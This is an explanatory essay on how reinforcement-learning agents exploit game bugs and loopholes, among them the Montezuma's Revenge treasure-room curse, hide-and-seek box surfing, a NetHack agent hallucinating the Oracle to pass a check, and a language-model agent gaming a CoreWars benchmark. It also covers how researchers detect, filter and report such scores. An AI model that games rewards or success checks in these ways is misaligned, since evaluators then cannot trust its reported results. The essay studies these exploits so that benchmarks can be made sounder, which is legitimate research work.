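Some of Mhammedi and Cohan's best agents wait for the key even when they could fetch another. They move back and forth between the first room and the next until the key reappears, which sometimes lets them finish a level sooner. Mhammedi and Cohan credit this trick for the especially high scores of their best training runs, the highest of which averaged 263,111 points.

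Researchers who use the game to test exploration may dislike this, because the agent avoids the distant rooms. But it still opens doors with keys and finishes levels, so even someone who thinks play must serve the game's purpose has little reason to object.

### The treasure room curse

Players knew how to stay in the treasure room before Ecoffet's team reported it. Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge* credits the trick to Enrique Rodriguez and explains that the player must enter the room and keep pushing against the right side until the music stops. The player then doesn't fall through the floor and can collect gems until the score rolls over at a million, but the "curse" is that the player can't leave the room.

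*Go-Explore* found the same trick without instructions. The method keeps an archive of situations it has reached, grouping together those that look alike when the screen is shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels. It picks a saved situation, restores the emulator to that exact state and explores from there with random actions. When it reaches a new kind of situation, it saves the moves that led there, and it replaces them if it later finds a way to get there with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves. The team trains a neural network agent only afterward, from the best games in the archive.

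The method's random actions may have helped it find the curse. At each step, it repeated the previous action with 95 percent probability, so it held an action for about 20 steps on average, or 1.3 seconds of play. Holding one direction for that long is a good way to push against a wall, though it is clumsy for getting past traps.

The team ran this search 100 times, and 57 runs completed level one. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring game used the curse. Moving to the next level offered no scoring advantage, because the agent would have had to survive new rooms to earn points it could collect in the treasure room without that risk.

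The curse is probably a bug, because it stops players from progressing. The treasure room normally moves the player on to the next level, but pushing against a wall prevents this. The key's return, by contrast, lets players continue, which is the argument for thinking it intentional. Ecoffet's team also called the curse a "little-known bug" and cited the players' list, but that doesn't settle the question, since such lists include hidden jokes as well as errors. Trapping greedy players with endless treasure could be such a joke, and a programmer's testimony could still show that the curse was intentional.

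To keep the curse out of training, Ecoffet's team kept only the games that ended on the highest level their run had reached. A player under the curse can never leave the level, so a game that reached level two can't have used the curse on level one. This gave them one game from each of the 57 runs. They trained five agents, each on ten of these games, and the agents averaged 43,763 points. The team reports an average of 57,439 for the search itself. That figure probably includes points from the curse, because the paper describes the filter only as a step in choosing games for training.

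In another set of runs, the team needed no filter. It gave the method some knowledge of the game, including the current level, and made it less likely to return to earlier levels. Situations one level behind the furthest point got a tenth of the usual weight, and those two levels behind got a hundredth. These runs completed nine levels on average, and none of their highest-scoring games used the curse.

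If the human record holder used the curse, the team held the agents to a stricter rule than the human when comparing them with that record.

Mhammedi and Cohan remove the curse from tests of their trained agents by discarding any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. Their threshold seems generous. The best single game in *Go-Explore* earned 18,003,200 points over 1,441 levels, or about 12,500 per level. An agent would have to earn more than twice that amount from gems alone, without collecting a key or opening a door in between, before a game without the curse was discarded.

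### The platform that takes keys

Mhammedi and Cohan found the remaining behavior while testing a new search method. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. In each copy, the method chooses a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps, stopping early if it earns points. It then picks the surviving copy with the highest score in each group, breaking ties in favor of the one in the least familiar situation. To measure familiarity, the researchers train a neural network on the screens the search has visited, and its errors tend to be larger on screens it has rarely seen.

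Copies in which the player has died restart from the winner's position. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group restarts from that position, and any group whose best score is below the overall best moves to the leading copy's position. The search's best games then serve as demonstrations for a second phase, which trains an agent with a version of Salimans and Chen's method, since the search itself does not produce one.

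This search is especially vulnerable to rewards that can be repeated forever, because it ranks copies by score and prefers unfamiliar places only to break ties. The copy that finds such a reward becomes the winner, and soon the other copies continue from its position, with no preference for unfamiliar places strong enough to draw them away.

The middle room of each level contains such a reward. A skull rolls along a platform there, and a rope hangs to its right. If the player jumps left from the rope and hits the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The player can then return to the first room, wait for the key to reappear and do it again.

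This loop combines a feature with a bug. If keys never came back, the platform could give a reward only once for each key in the level. If the platform took no keys, a returning key would only help the player open doors. Researchers who still thought the key's return was a fault might have removed it and left the platform unchanged. That would have stopped the loop but, according to Mhammedi and Cohan, it would also have made some levels impossible to finish.

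The evidence that the platform's reward is a bug is fairly weak. The reward seems to fit the game bug taxonomy's category for actions that earn more or less reward than expected. But Salimans and Chen didn't expect the key to return either, and they seem to have been wrong to call that a flaw. A better reason to call the reward a bug is that no level is known to need a platform that takes keys, and a player who loses a key there may be unable to open the next door.

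The game also takes a key and awards points when the player opens a door, so it may be treating the platform as a door. Researchers could test this by comparing the two rewards and checking whether any door is open afterward.

Mhammedi and Cohan observed the bug in ALE and describe it as previously undocumented. Until someone tries the jump on a console, the bug could be in the emulator rather than the game.

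They block the reward with a detector that runs whenever a copy of the game earns points. It first checks whether the player is in the middle room, by comparing a square of 20 by 20 pixels with saved images of the same part of that room on different levels. The comparison uses the Euclidean distance

*d* = √[(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + … + (*p*₄₀₀ − *q*₄₀₀)²],

where *p* and *q* are the brightness values of matching pixels. A small *d* means that the images are nearly the same.

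The detector then checks for a jump by measuring how much the pixels around the rope change from one frame to the next across the last four frames. If the largest change exceeds a threshold, it infers that the player has just jumped.

When both checks succeed, the method treats that copy as if the player had died. The copy can't become the winner and restarts from the winner's position. The search loses only the moves since the last saved position, at most 15 steps or one second of play. The copy's moves before the jump stay in the search tree, so the method can still explore other ways of crossing the room.

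### Asking players, programmers and the game itself

A list compiled by players can provide the steps for testing a behavior, as one did for the curse. But it doesn't prove that the behavior occurs on a console, because the players who compile these lists also use emulators.

Another entry on the same Atari Compendium page describes a room with an exit that nobody can reach. Luc Pycke modified the game in the Stella emulator so that the character appeared on the far side, and found an invisible wall blocking the way out. His test showed what the game does, but not whether the programmers wanted the wall there. According to the page, the 8-bit computer version also has an unreachable exit, so it probably isn't just a mistake in the Atari version.

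The Atari Compendium page mentions neither the returning key nor the platform, but this is only weak evidence that players didn't know about them. Players who considered the key's return normal had no reason to list it, and someone who hit the platform might have noticed only that a key was gone.

Later levels provide stronger evidence, and researchers could test Mhammedi and Cohan's argument about them experimentally. In Pitfall, Mhammedi and Cohan kept changing the game's memory so the clock wouldn't run out during their search. Researchers could use the same technique in Montezuma's Revenge to stop the first room's key from returning, then see where capable agents get stuck. An agent might fail for other reasons, so they would also have to map the level and confirm that it has more locks that must be opened than keys.

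A manual would help if it mentioned the behavior, as the Q*bert manual did with extra lives. A note in the Montezuma's Revenge manual that keys return would confirm the feature. We would learn little from the lack of one, since manuals leave out many things, including anything the programmers wanted players to discover.

Only the people who made a particular version of a game can say what they intended, and even they may not remember decades later. Warren Davis couldn't settle the question about Q*bert because he hadn't made the version at issue.

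### When a filter removes honest play

Researchers write these filters by hand, and each one relies on a sign that usually accompanies the exploit. A filter can therefore sometimes flag legitimate play that produces the same sign, or miss an exploit that doesn't produce it.

| Filter | Honest play it could remove | Exploits it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discard games that ended below the highest level reached | A game that collected a lot of treasure on level one but ended in an ordinary death | The curse on the highest level itself |
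| Discard games with 30 consecutive rewards of 1,000 points | Many levels of normal play before the agent triggered the curse | Any loop that pays a different amount |
| Block points in the middle room after movement near the rope | Points earned there for something else, such as killing an enemy | The same bug after a different movement, or on a screen that doesn't match the saved images |

The platform detector doesn't check whether the player has lost a key, although the bug can't occur unless that happens. Adding this check would keep the detector from flagging an agent that earned points for another reason. The check should be easy to add, because the screen shows the player's keys, and Ecoffet's team already counted them by matching the shape of a key in that part of the image.

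The detector could also identify the room more directly by reading its number from the game's memory, as *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* does. Ecoffet's team avoided this because the room number and the player's position update at different times when the player changes rooms. That timing difference shouldn't matter for the platform, which the player hits in the middle of a room.

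The movement check is also crude. It uses the largest change in any pixel, so it can't tell the player from another moving object. This probably causes few false alarms, since an alarm also requires the player to earn points in that room at about the same moment. A false alarm during the search does little harm unless the only way forward triggers one every time.

Filtering test scores can do more harm. Mhammedi and Cohan test each trained agent in 500 games. Suppose an agent triggers the curse in 100 of those games, and the researchers average its scores from the other 400. If the agent triggers the curse only after completing many levels, the filter removes some of its best games and the average is too low. The average is too high if the agent triggers the curse on level one, because the filter then removes games in which it would have got stuck almost at once. Reporting how many games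 the filter removed would let readers judge how serious the problem is. Researchers could also keep the points earned before the agent entered the treasure room and discard only the rest.

A filter may also be dropped too soon. Mhammedi and Cohan use the platform detector only during the search. In the second phase, the agent learns from the game's original rewards, and after matching a demonstration it may play for up to about 1,100 more frames. It could rediscover the platform then, just as the Road Runner agent found a new way to die. The check for 1,000-point rewards wouldn't catch this unless the platform gave exactly 1,000 points. Mhammedi and Cohan attribute their highest scores to the returning key, but an agent repeatedly exploiting the platform would also keep going back for that key. Checking whether the key disappears near the skull would distinguish the two explanations.

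## When researchers built or altered the game themselves

To judge the returning key in Montezuma's Revenge, researchers had to guess what its programmers wanted in 1984. People who build their own game can say what they wanted, which sometimes makes the agent's behavior easier to judge. But the most surprising behavior usually involves something they hadn't thought of, so they had no intention about it. They have to decide whether to allow it after they have seen it, when they may already have a reason to prefer one answer.

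### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of one to three agents each to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena at OpenAI. The agents could move around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place so that the other team couldn't move them. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers had to stand still for the first 96. After that, the hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents earned nothing for touching objects. The researchers wanted to see whether competition alone would lead the agents to use tools.

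Accounts differ on how often hiders ran away forever in the early arena without edges. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarized OpenAI's findings at the time, wrote that it happened "in rare cases". To keep the agents in "a reasonable space", the researchers penalized them 10 points for leaving a square 18 meters wide.

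Within those limits, the seekers at first chased and the hiders fled. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a fort and jump in. The hiders countered this after only 10 million more games by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building.

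None of this surprised the researchers, who thought the agents had run out of ideas, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers started to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp and step onto the box. They then rode the box across the arena to the fort and jumped in. The researchers called this box surfing. By about 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock all the boxes before they built their fort.

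### How an agent rides a box

A person standing on a crate can't move it across a room by walking. Walking pushes backward on whatever is underfoot, so the person's feet push the crate back exactly as hard as the crate pushes the person forward. The two forces cancel, so the crate and its rider stay where they are.

The simulated agents don't walk. Their movement action applies a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground, and nothing receives a push in the opposite direction. Grabbing an object attaches the agent to it. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself forward, the box therefore has to come along. Together they accelerate at

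*a* = (*F* − *f*) / (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ),

where *F* is the force the agent applies to itself, *f* is the friction between the box and the floor, and *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ are the masses of the agent and the box. For the person on the crate, the walking forces contribute nothing to *F*.

The code did what the researchers had written, since agents surf a box with the same movement action they use to cross the floor. The researchers hadn't considered what that action would do on top of a box. OpenAI said in its announcement that the agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". So asking the researchers what they intended doesn't settle whether box surfing is a bug, because they had no intention about it.

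### Choosing after the fact

Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth of six strategies that emerged from competition. Near the end of the same paper, they also list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and they hope for future environments without such "unwanted behaviors". Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected it to happen, "but it was exciting when it did".

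The team had something to gain from keeping box surfing. The paper's main result is six rounds of strategy and counterstrategy, and the last two are box surfing and the defense against it. If the researchers had changed the movement action so that riders couldn't push themselves along, they would probably have had only four rounds to report.

OpenAI's researchers left a different physics trick out of their six strategies. Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. This had the same effect as locking the ramp at the edge, which the researchers counted as the fourth strategy, but they described the vanishing ramp as an abuse of the simulator's contact physics.

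The researchers never stated a rule for telling bugs from strategies, but most of their choices would fit the rule that a trick counts as strategy if the other side can counter it. Hiders can counter box surfing by locking the boxes, though teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Seekers can do little about a hider who runs away forever or a ramp that has left the arena.

A variant of the game doesn't fit this rule. In it, the seekers tried to collect 50 pieces of food and the hiders tried to stop them. Baker and colleagues designed it hoping the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the time when the seekers couldn't move to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The seekers couldn't counter this. The researchers still called this an "extremely efficient and effective strategy" and pointed out how well the hiders worked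 together. When the researchers changed the penalties for standing near the walls, the hiders kept trapping the seekers in slightly different ways.

The researchers seem to have welcomed behavior that showed cooperation or inventive use of objects, which is what they were looking for. That standard is reasonable for their experiment, but it fits poorly with their emphasis on the agents' skills being "physically grounded", because no real box moves the way a surfed box does. Someone who wanted to train robots in this arena would have to reject box surfing along with the vanishing ramp. A rule set before training, such as one forbidding agents to move an object without something to push against, would have excluded box surfing whatever the team thought of it.

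### Letting the built-in player fight

Samvelyan and colleagues had a clearer standard for their StarCraft II battles because they had said what the battles were supposed to test. Each agent sees only what is near its own unit, so a team has to learn to coordinate. The researchers also restricted attack orders to enemies within shooting range, partly to limit how much agents could rely on a built-in command that automatically walks a unit to a distant enemy and attacks it.

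So when the agents ran out of the controlled area and left the fighting to StarCraft's built-in player, nobody had to debate whether this was a strategy. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that these early experiments used no reward shaping, so the behavior didn't come from the usual reward for damage, which led other agents to farm regrowing shields. The published version of the test offers a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the early experiments used something similar, the agents were already being rewarded for exactly what the researchers wanted, which would explain why the researchers repaired the boundary instead of changing the reward.

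The built-in player also controlled the enemy army, so once the agents had left, the same program was probably commanding both sides. In a battle between equal armies, the agents' side should then win about half the time, a big improvement for agents that haven't learned to fight. The trick would help less in one of the uneven battles, such as five marines against six. To measure the effect, the researchers could have written a short script that moves every unit out of the area. If the script won as often as the trained agents, their win rate would not be evidence of coordination.

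### Fireballs that never form

Researchers can also replace a game with a neural network trained to imitate it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, did this with a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player tries to stay alive while monsters throw fireballs across a room. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the scenario counts as solved when the player survives an average of 750 steps.

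Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player was about to die. Together, the two networks could simulate the game. They then trained a very small agent, with 1,088 adjustable values, entirely inside this simulation.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the agent found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters in the imitation game from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. The imitation had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable when the agent moved in ways rarely seen in random play. The agent also received the prediction network's internal state as part of its input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to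 the game engine's memory.

This case is easy to judge because the imitation is supposed to behave like Doom, and the original game is still available to check against. A trick that works only in the imitation is equivalent to an emulator bug. Ha and Schmidhuber could also run any agent in the original game and compare its scores, which they did for agents trained at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random the imitation's predictions are.

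| Temperature in training | Average steps survived in the imitation | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that pressed buttons at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the imitation had learned nothing useful. But the top row doesn't measure the fireball trick, because at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters don't fire whatever the agent does, which leaves it nothing to exploit or learn. A drop in score from the imitation to the real game shows that the imitation is wrong somewhere, but not whether the agent exploited the error or merely trained in a game that was too easy.

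Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature rather than trying to correct each false prediction. This made the imitation harder and its errors less dependable, so the agent gained less from relying on them. Sticky actions similarly make memorized button presses less reliable. But too much randomness hurts, as the last row shows, because the agent can no longer learn much.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

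Other researchers leave the game unchanged and add a task of their own. In the NetHack Learning Environment, the standard research package for NetHack, one task gives the agent a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. Reaching her by accident is so hard that agents had made no real progress without copying human players.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model, Llama 2, to create an additional reward for their agent. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages that NetHack displays during play, such as "The door opens", and asked which one suggested more progress. They then trained a smaller network to predict these preferences and used its output as the reward. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of its games, though Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40 percent.

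But it almost never left the first level. It survived there, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. The agent killed the mold and ate it. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to stay alive until the monster looked like the Oracle. The research software checked only whether a character next to the agent appeared to be the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

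The fault was in the wrapper, which relied on the player's view of the dungeon. NetHack itself was working properly, since hallucination is meant to mislead the player about what is nearby. If the program sets the rules, then the check defines the task and the agent completed it, but the people who wrote the task named it after a character the agent never met.

Klissarov and colleagues tested a corrected version of the task in which success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. Agents trained on it still found the real Oracle, though less often. This result is better evidence than a video or the original success rate, because it shows what the method can do without the loophole.

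Not every agent used the loophole, though it was available to all of them. An agent trained only on the reward for reaching the Oracle never discovered it, probably because it wasn't good enough at surviving. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama 2 without really changing the meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended. So a task can seem sound for years and still contain a loophole that a more capable agent, or one with slightly different incentives, will find.

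### Phantom tools and moving flowers

A Minecraft agent from OpenAI benefited from a similar mistake. It had learned from a large collection of online videos of people playing, and its researchers then rewarded it for obtaining useful items. Dharna and colleagues report that it learned to get items without making them or spending any materials, by clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment.

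Minecraft didn't count this as crafting and wouldn't let the agent use the item, but the reward code counted it anyway. The game's own rules are enough to judge this case, because an item the agent can't use isn't a working tool. The trick also hurt the agent later, because it collected the reward for a crafting table without having one, and it needed a real table to make a pickaxe. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games, when players make these basic items properly, didn't have this problem.

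The programmer Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing screens unlike any it had seen before, hoping that it would explore. The agent left the first house and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passersby kept producing slightly different images. The game was working correctly, and Whidden changed the reward so that a screen had to differ more to count as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map.

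Neither agent was a language model that reads about the game and decides what to do. Researchers could write the rules in such a player's instructions, for example that a hallucinated Oracle doesn't count, so the excuse that nobody had told it the rules would be much weaker.

Motif offers only indirect evidence on whether a language model playing the game would follow instructions, because its language model judged messages and never played. Adding a sentence that told the model to prefer agents that maximize their gold led to agents that collected about twice as much, so plain instructions can have a large effect. But a rewording that should have made no difference also determined whether an agent looked for the real Oracle or a hallucinated one.

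### Bugs planted on purpose

Game companies want to find exploits before their customers do. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) tried using learning agents to test games at Electronic Arts, a large game publisher. They built small test maps for a first-person shooter and planted faults in two of them. One map had a wall that looked solid but that players could walk through. The other also had five areas where players would get stuck.

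Automated testers usually follow a navigation mesh, a prepared map of the surfaces where characters can walk. They take the shortest route on that map, so they never test whether a wall it marks as solid really is. The learning agents had no such map and controlled their movement much like a person with a gamepad. They received a reward for getting closer to a goal and an equal penalty for moving away.

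The scripted tester walked around the false wall, while the learning agents soon discovered they could go through it. On the other map, the researchers marked where agents ran out of time, and the marks clustered in all five planted traps.

A reward based on distance would have stopped the CoastRunners boat from gaining by circling, but it did not stop these agents from walking through a wall. They were making real progress toward the goal, and the only fault was in the map.

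Training took between 50 million and a billion frames, depending on the map. The team's five computers could perform about 30,000 game actions per second. On the map with the false wall, the agents needed 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward, which would take about 50 minutes at that speed.

The researchers knew where the faults were and could check the results against a list they had made beforehand, but testers of an unfinished game have no such list. When an agent runs out of time, it may be stuck or it may not have learned to climb, and someone has to look at the spot to find out which. Fully trained agents also settle on one fast route, so they could miss a second, slower shortcut. Bergdahl and colleagues found that agents covered the map more evenly early in training, so those early attempts are worth keeping.

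The agents produce a map of where they went, but they can't report that they have found a bug. A developer has to notice that a path crosses a wall, then decide whether to make the wall solid or, as Capcom did with combos, keep the accident and let players use it.

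## What the reported score should count

Once researchers know where an agent's points came from, they have to decide what score to report. They can keep the original score, exclude the affected games, patch the game and retrain the agent, or report scores both with and without the exploit. The flashing platforms in Q*bert show how much the reported score can depend on this choice.

### Thirty games of Q*bert

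Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested their trained network in 30 games, and it seems to have reached the glitch in eight of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that it scored 1,000,000 in each of those eight games and an invented 5,000 in each of the other 22. The mean is then (8 × 1,000,000 + 22 × 5,000) / 30, or about 270,000, although no game ended near that score.

Now add an invented rival that never finds the glitch and scores 12,000 every time.

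| Measure | Agent with the glitch | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 30 games | 270,333 | 12,000 |
| Median of all 30 games | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Mean of the games without the glitch | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Games with the glitch | 8 | 0 |

The first agent wins by a factor of 22 on the mean and loses by more than half on the other two scores.

Luck also has a large effect on the mean. One more glitched game would raise it by about 33,000, nearly three times the rival's score. The median looks steadier only because the glitch appeared in fewer than half of the games. The median would still be 5,000 with 14 glitched games but would rise to 1,000,000 with 16.

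### Keep, filter or patch

Researchers who keep the full mean don't need a detector or an opinion about proper play, and anyone with the same software can check their figure. The full mean suits the question of how many points an algorithm can find. But a reader who sees only "270,000" will probably think the agent plays Q*bert well, when it did badly in 22 of 30 games.

Filtering takes little effort and shows the agent's ordinary play, but it hides how often the agent used the exploit, and the remaining games may not be typical. The Q*bert agent had to finish the first level before it could trigger the glitch, so discarding the eight games with the glitch also discards eight successful plays of the first level.

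Only patching the game and retraining the agent shows what it would have learned without the exploit. Researchers don't have the source code of most Atari games, but they can overwrite a game's memory during play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used this method to make more than 224 variations of 33 games.

Their results are also a reason not to simply run an old agent on a patched game. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, and agents had learned to judge the ball's position from the paddle. When the researchers kept that paddle still after each return, which should make the game easier, the agents played worse. People in an online study adapted to such changes far better. A low score on a patched game may therefore come from the patch itself, and researchers have to retrain the agent to find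 out. In 2019, that took Toromanoff and colleagues just under a week per game on one graphics processor.

Patching also gives up some of the independence from researchers that made Atari games attractive as tests. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) warns that researchers who build their own games can introduce faulty rewards and their own biases. Researchers who patch whatever they dislike in an existing game could do the same.

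### What sticky actions can show

Researchers can also make exact button sequences harder to repeat. Machado and colleagues showed why this matters with an algorithm called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, with occasional random changes. In Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points, while DQN, which chooses its actions based on the screen, averaged 673.

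Their remedy was sticky actions, which repeat the previous action at each frame with a probability of 0.25. A new action then takes effect on time 75 percent of the time, one frame late about 19 percent of the time, and later still about 6 percent of the time. The average delay is only a third of a frame, but it sharply reduced the Brute's Space Invaders score, to 148, while DQN's hardly changed, at 687. In Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 and DQN's only from 3,501 to 3,123.

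A gentler test is to begin each game with a random wait, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did. Machado and colleagues objected that everything after the wait is still predictable, so an agent can exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence. They gave Q*bert as an example some months before the flashing platforms became news. They credit a personal communication from Ziyu Wang and don't describe the bug, so it may not be the flashing-platform bug.

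The two tests can give very different results. Salimans and Chen ran both on their Montezuma's Revenge agent, which had scored 74,500 points. After random waits of up to 30 steps, it still matched the score of their 71,500-point demonstration in most games. Under sticky actions, its average fell to about 10,000. They say human players also lose points under such disturbances, but fewer. Because sticky actions make the game somewhat harder for everyone, memorized timing may not explain the whole drop.

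The drop is not evidence of a bug, because a fair strategy can be this fragile if it depends on exact timing. The agent beat the demonstration's score by picking up more diamonds. Its one surprising trick was to use a key that returns, which is very probably a feature of the game.

A glitch can also be robust to sticky actions, which randomly repeat the player's previous action. To stay in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player keeps pushing in one direction, so repeating the previous action changes nothing. Mhammedi and Cohan, in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, found the platform that takes keys while sticky actions were on, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because their search keeps its luckiest copies and the jump had to work only once.

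Sticky actions also don't reliably keep a fragile glitch out of the average. Suppose a glitch needs ten new inputs, each on an exact frame. An agent that tries it once per game succeeds with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about once in 18 games. If the glitch is worth a million points, it still adds about 56,000 to the mean.

Tests of language-model agents have a similar weakness. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to write one strong program for CoreWars, a contest between computer programs. The test ran 100 rounds against the same opponent and let the program save data between rounds. The agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies, then stuck with whichever had won more often. The paper calls this a loophole and recommends changing opponents and erasing the saved data. But in a match of 100 rounds, learning an opponent's habits could also count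 as good play.

### Minutes allowed

The time limit also affects the score. Machado and colleagues stopped games after five minutes, while most other researchers allowed 30. In Atlantis, where the player defends a city with guns, good agents never lose. Their scores grow roughly in proportion to time, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute one. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed that three agents had almost the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball. All three had survived until time ran out, so their scores mostly reflected the time limit.

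SABER, a proposed standard test, drops the time limit in principle, though in practice it stops games at 100 hours. It also ends a game after five minutes without a reward. This rule is meant to catch frozen games, but it also stops agents that have learned to do nothing, such as those that never serve in Tennis because they expect to lose the point.

SABER treats ordinary play more fairly, but it lets a repeatable exploit score far more. The five-minute rule never interrupts a loop that keeps scoring. A million points in just under 28 minutes is about 36,000 a minute, so the same Q*bert glitch would score at most about 180,000 points under a five-minute limit and about 216 million in 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues partly limit the effect on averages across games by counting a game that never ends as twice the human record.

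### Which human?

SABER also changes the human side of the comparison. Researchers usually put an agent's score *a* on a scale where random play is 0 percent and a human score is 100 percent. Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the usual human score with the world record *w*:

(*a* − *r*) / |*w* − *r*|,

where *r* is the score of random play. They found records for 58 of their 61 games. In Q*bert, random play earns 189 points, the usual human score is 13,455, and the record was 2,400,000.

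| Q*bert score | On the usual human scale | On the record scale |
|---|---|---|
| 270,333 (all games) | 2,036% | 11% |
| 5,000 (without the glitch) | 36% | 0.2% |

On the usual scale, the glitch makes an agent that plays much worse than a person seem twenty times better. The record scale makes the claim look less impressive, but the score still includes the effect of the glitch.

Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines DQN with six improvements, on the record scale.

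| Time limit | Median over games | Mean over games | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None (SABER) | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

These figures are old and don't describe what agents can do now, but they show how much a test's rules can affect scores. The median of Rainbow's original published scores was 4.20 percent, with a 30-minute limit. Under the rules of Machado and colleagues, which include sticky actions, the median was 2.61 percent. That difference is nearly as large as the one between Rainbow and the much older DQN.

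The choice of human baseline matters just as much for recent agents. In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan's agents averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge, which is 41 times the usual human score but only 16 percent of the human record SABER used.

A record shows what a very good player can do, usually after hours of play, so it is a better test of whether an agent is "superhuman". But it is one person's best game, and researchers compare it with an agent's average. Toromanoff and colleagues also list the records without saying which glitches the players could use, so researchers who filter an agent's games may be holding the agent to a stricter rule than the players.

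### What researchers do now

Sticky actions have become common. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) follows Machado and colleagues on 57 games, with a repeat probability of 0.25 and all 18 joystick actions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* also uses sticky actions, on ten hard games, and reports the average score over the last tenth of training. Reporting this average is safer than picking the best version of an agent afterward, which favors a version that happened to find a glitch.

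But researchers haven't settled on one procedure. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses sticky actions, but its agents choose a new action only every 16 frames instead of the usual four. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on random waits at the start. Another popular test, Atari 100k, limits training to about two hours of play (*STORI*, 2025), so an agent has little time to come across a rare glitch.

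*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a test for models that read both images and text, departs furthest from SABER. It switches sticky actions off and gives each model 30 seconds of play, starting a new game at once if the old one ends. Fu, Huo and colleagues chose a fixed time because telling a model to survive could change both the length of the game and the score. Thirty seconds leaves little time for farming, and probably too little to finish a level of Q*bert and set off the glitch. The setup also carries little penalty for dying and can't show whether a model would turn to an exploit in a longer game.

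Some researchers use statistics that give extreme scores less weight. Delfosse and colleagues report an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. For the 30 Q*bert games, this would remove most but not all of the glitch's effect, because the glitch occurred in eight games, slightly more than a quarter.

### Two columns

Speedrunners would list the Q*bert agent twice, once in any%, which allows glitches, and once in glitchless, which bans them. Researchers could likewise report two scores in separate columns. The first would be the average over all games. The second would ideally come from an agent trained with the glitch blocked or, failing that, from only the games in which the agent didn't use the glitch. Readers could then see the ranking flip between the two columns.

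Filtering takes almost no extra work. Researchers who already discard some games, as Mhammedi and Cohan do, would only have to publish the unfiltered average as well. A second training run takes much more work, but only games with a known exploit need one.

If a glitch lets an agent score points indefinitely, the score in the any% column measures how long the agent was allowed to play, as in Atlantis. The researchers would have to state the time limit, and the share of games with the glitch would be more informative than the total score.

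Somebody also has to decide what counts as a glitch. The researchers who trained the agent know the agent best, but they benefit from a high score. An AI model could judge the videos, but *GameWorld* (2026), a test with 170 tasks in 34 games, warns that AI judges, rules of thumb and software that reads on-screen text all add noise, so it checks results from the game's internal state. Other people can repeat such a check, but it only enforces a rule that someone has already written. The automatic check for the Oracle in NetHack accepted a hallucination.

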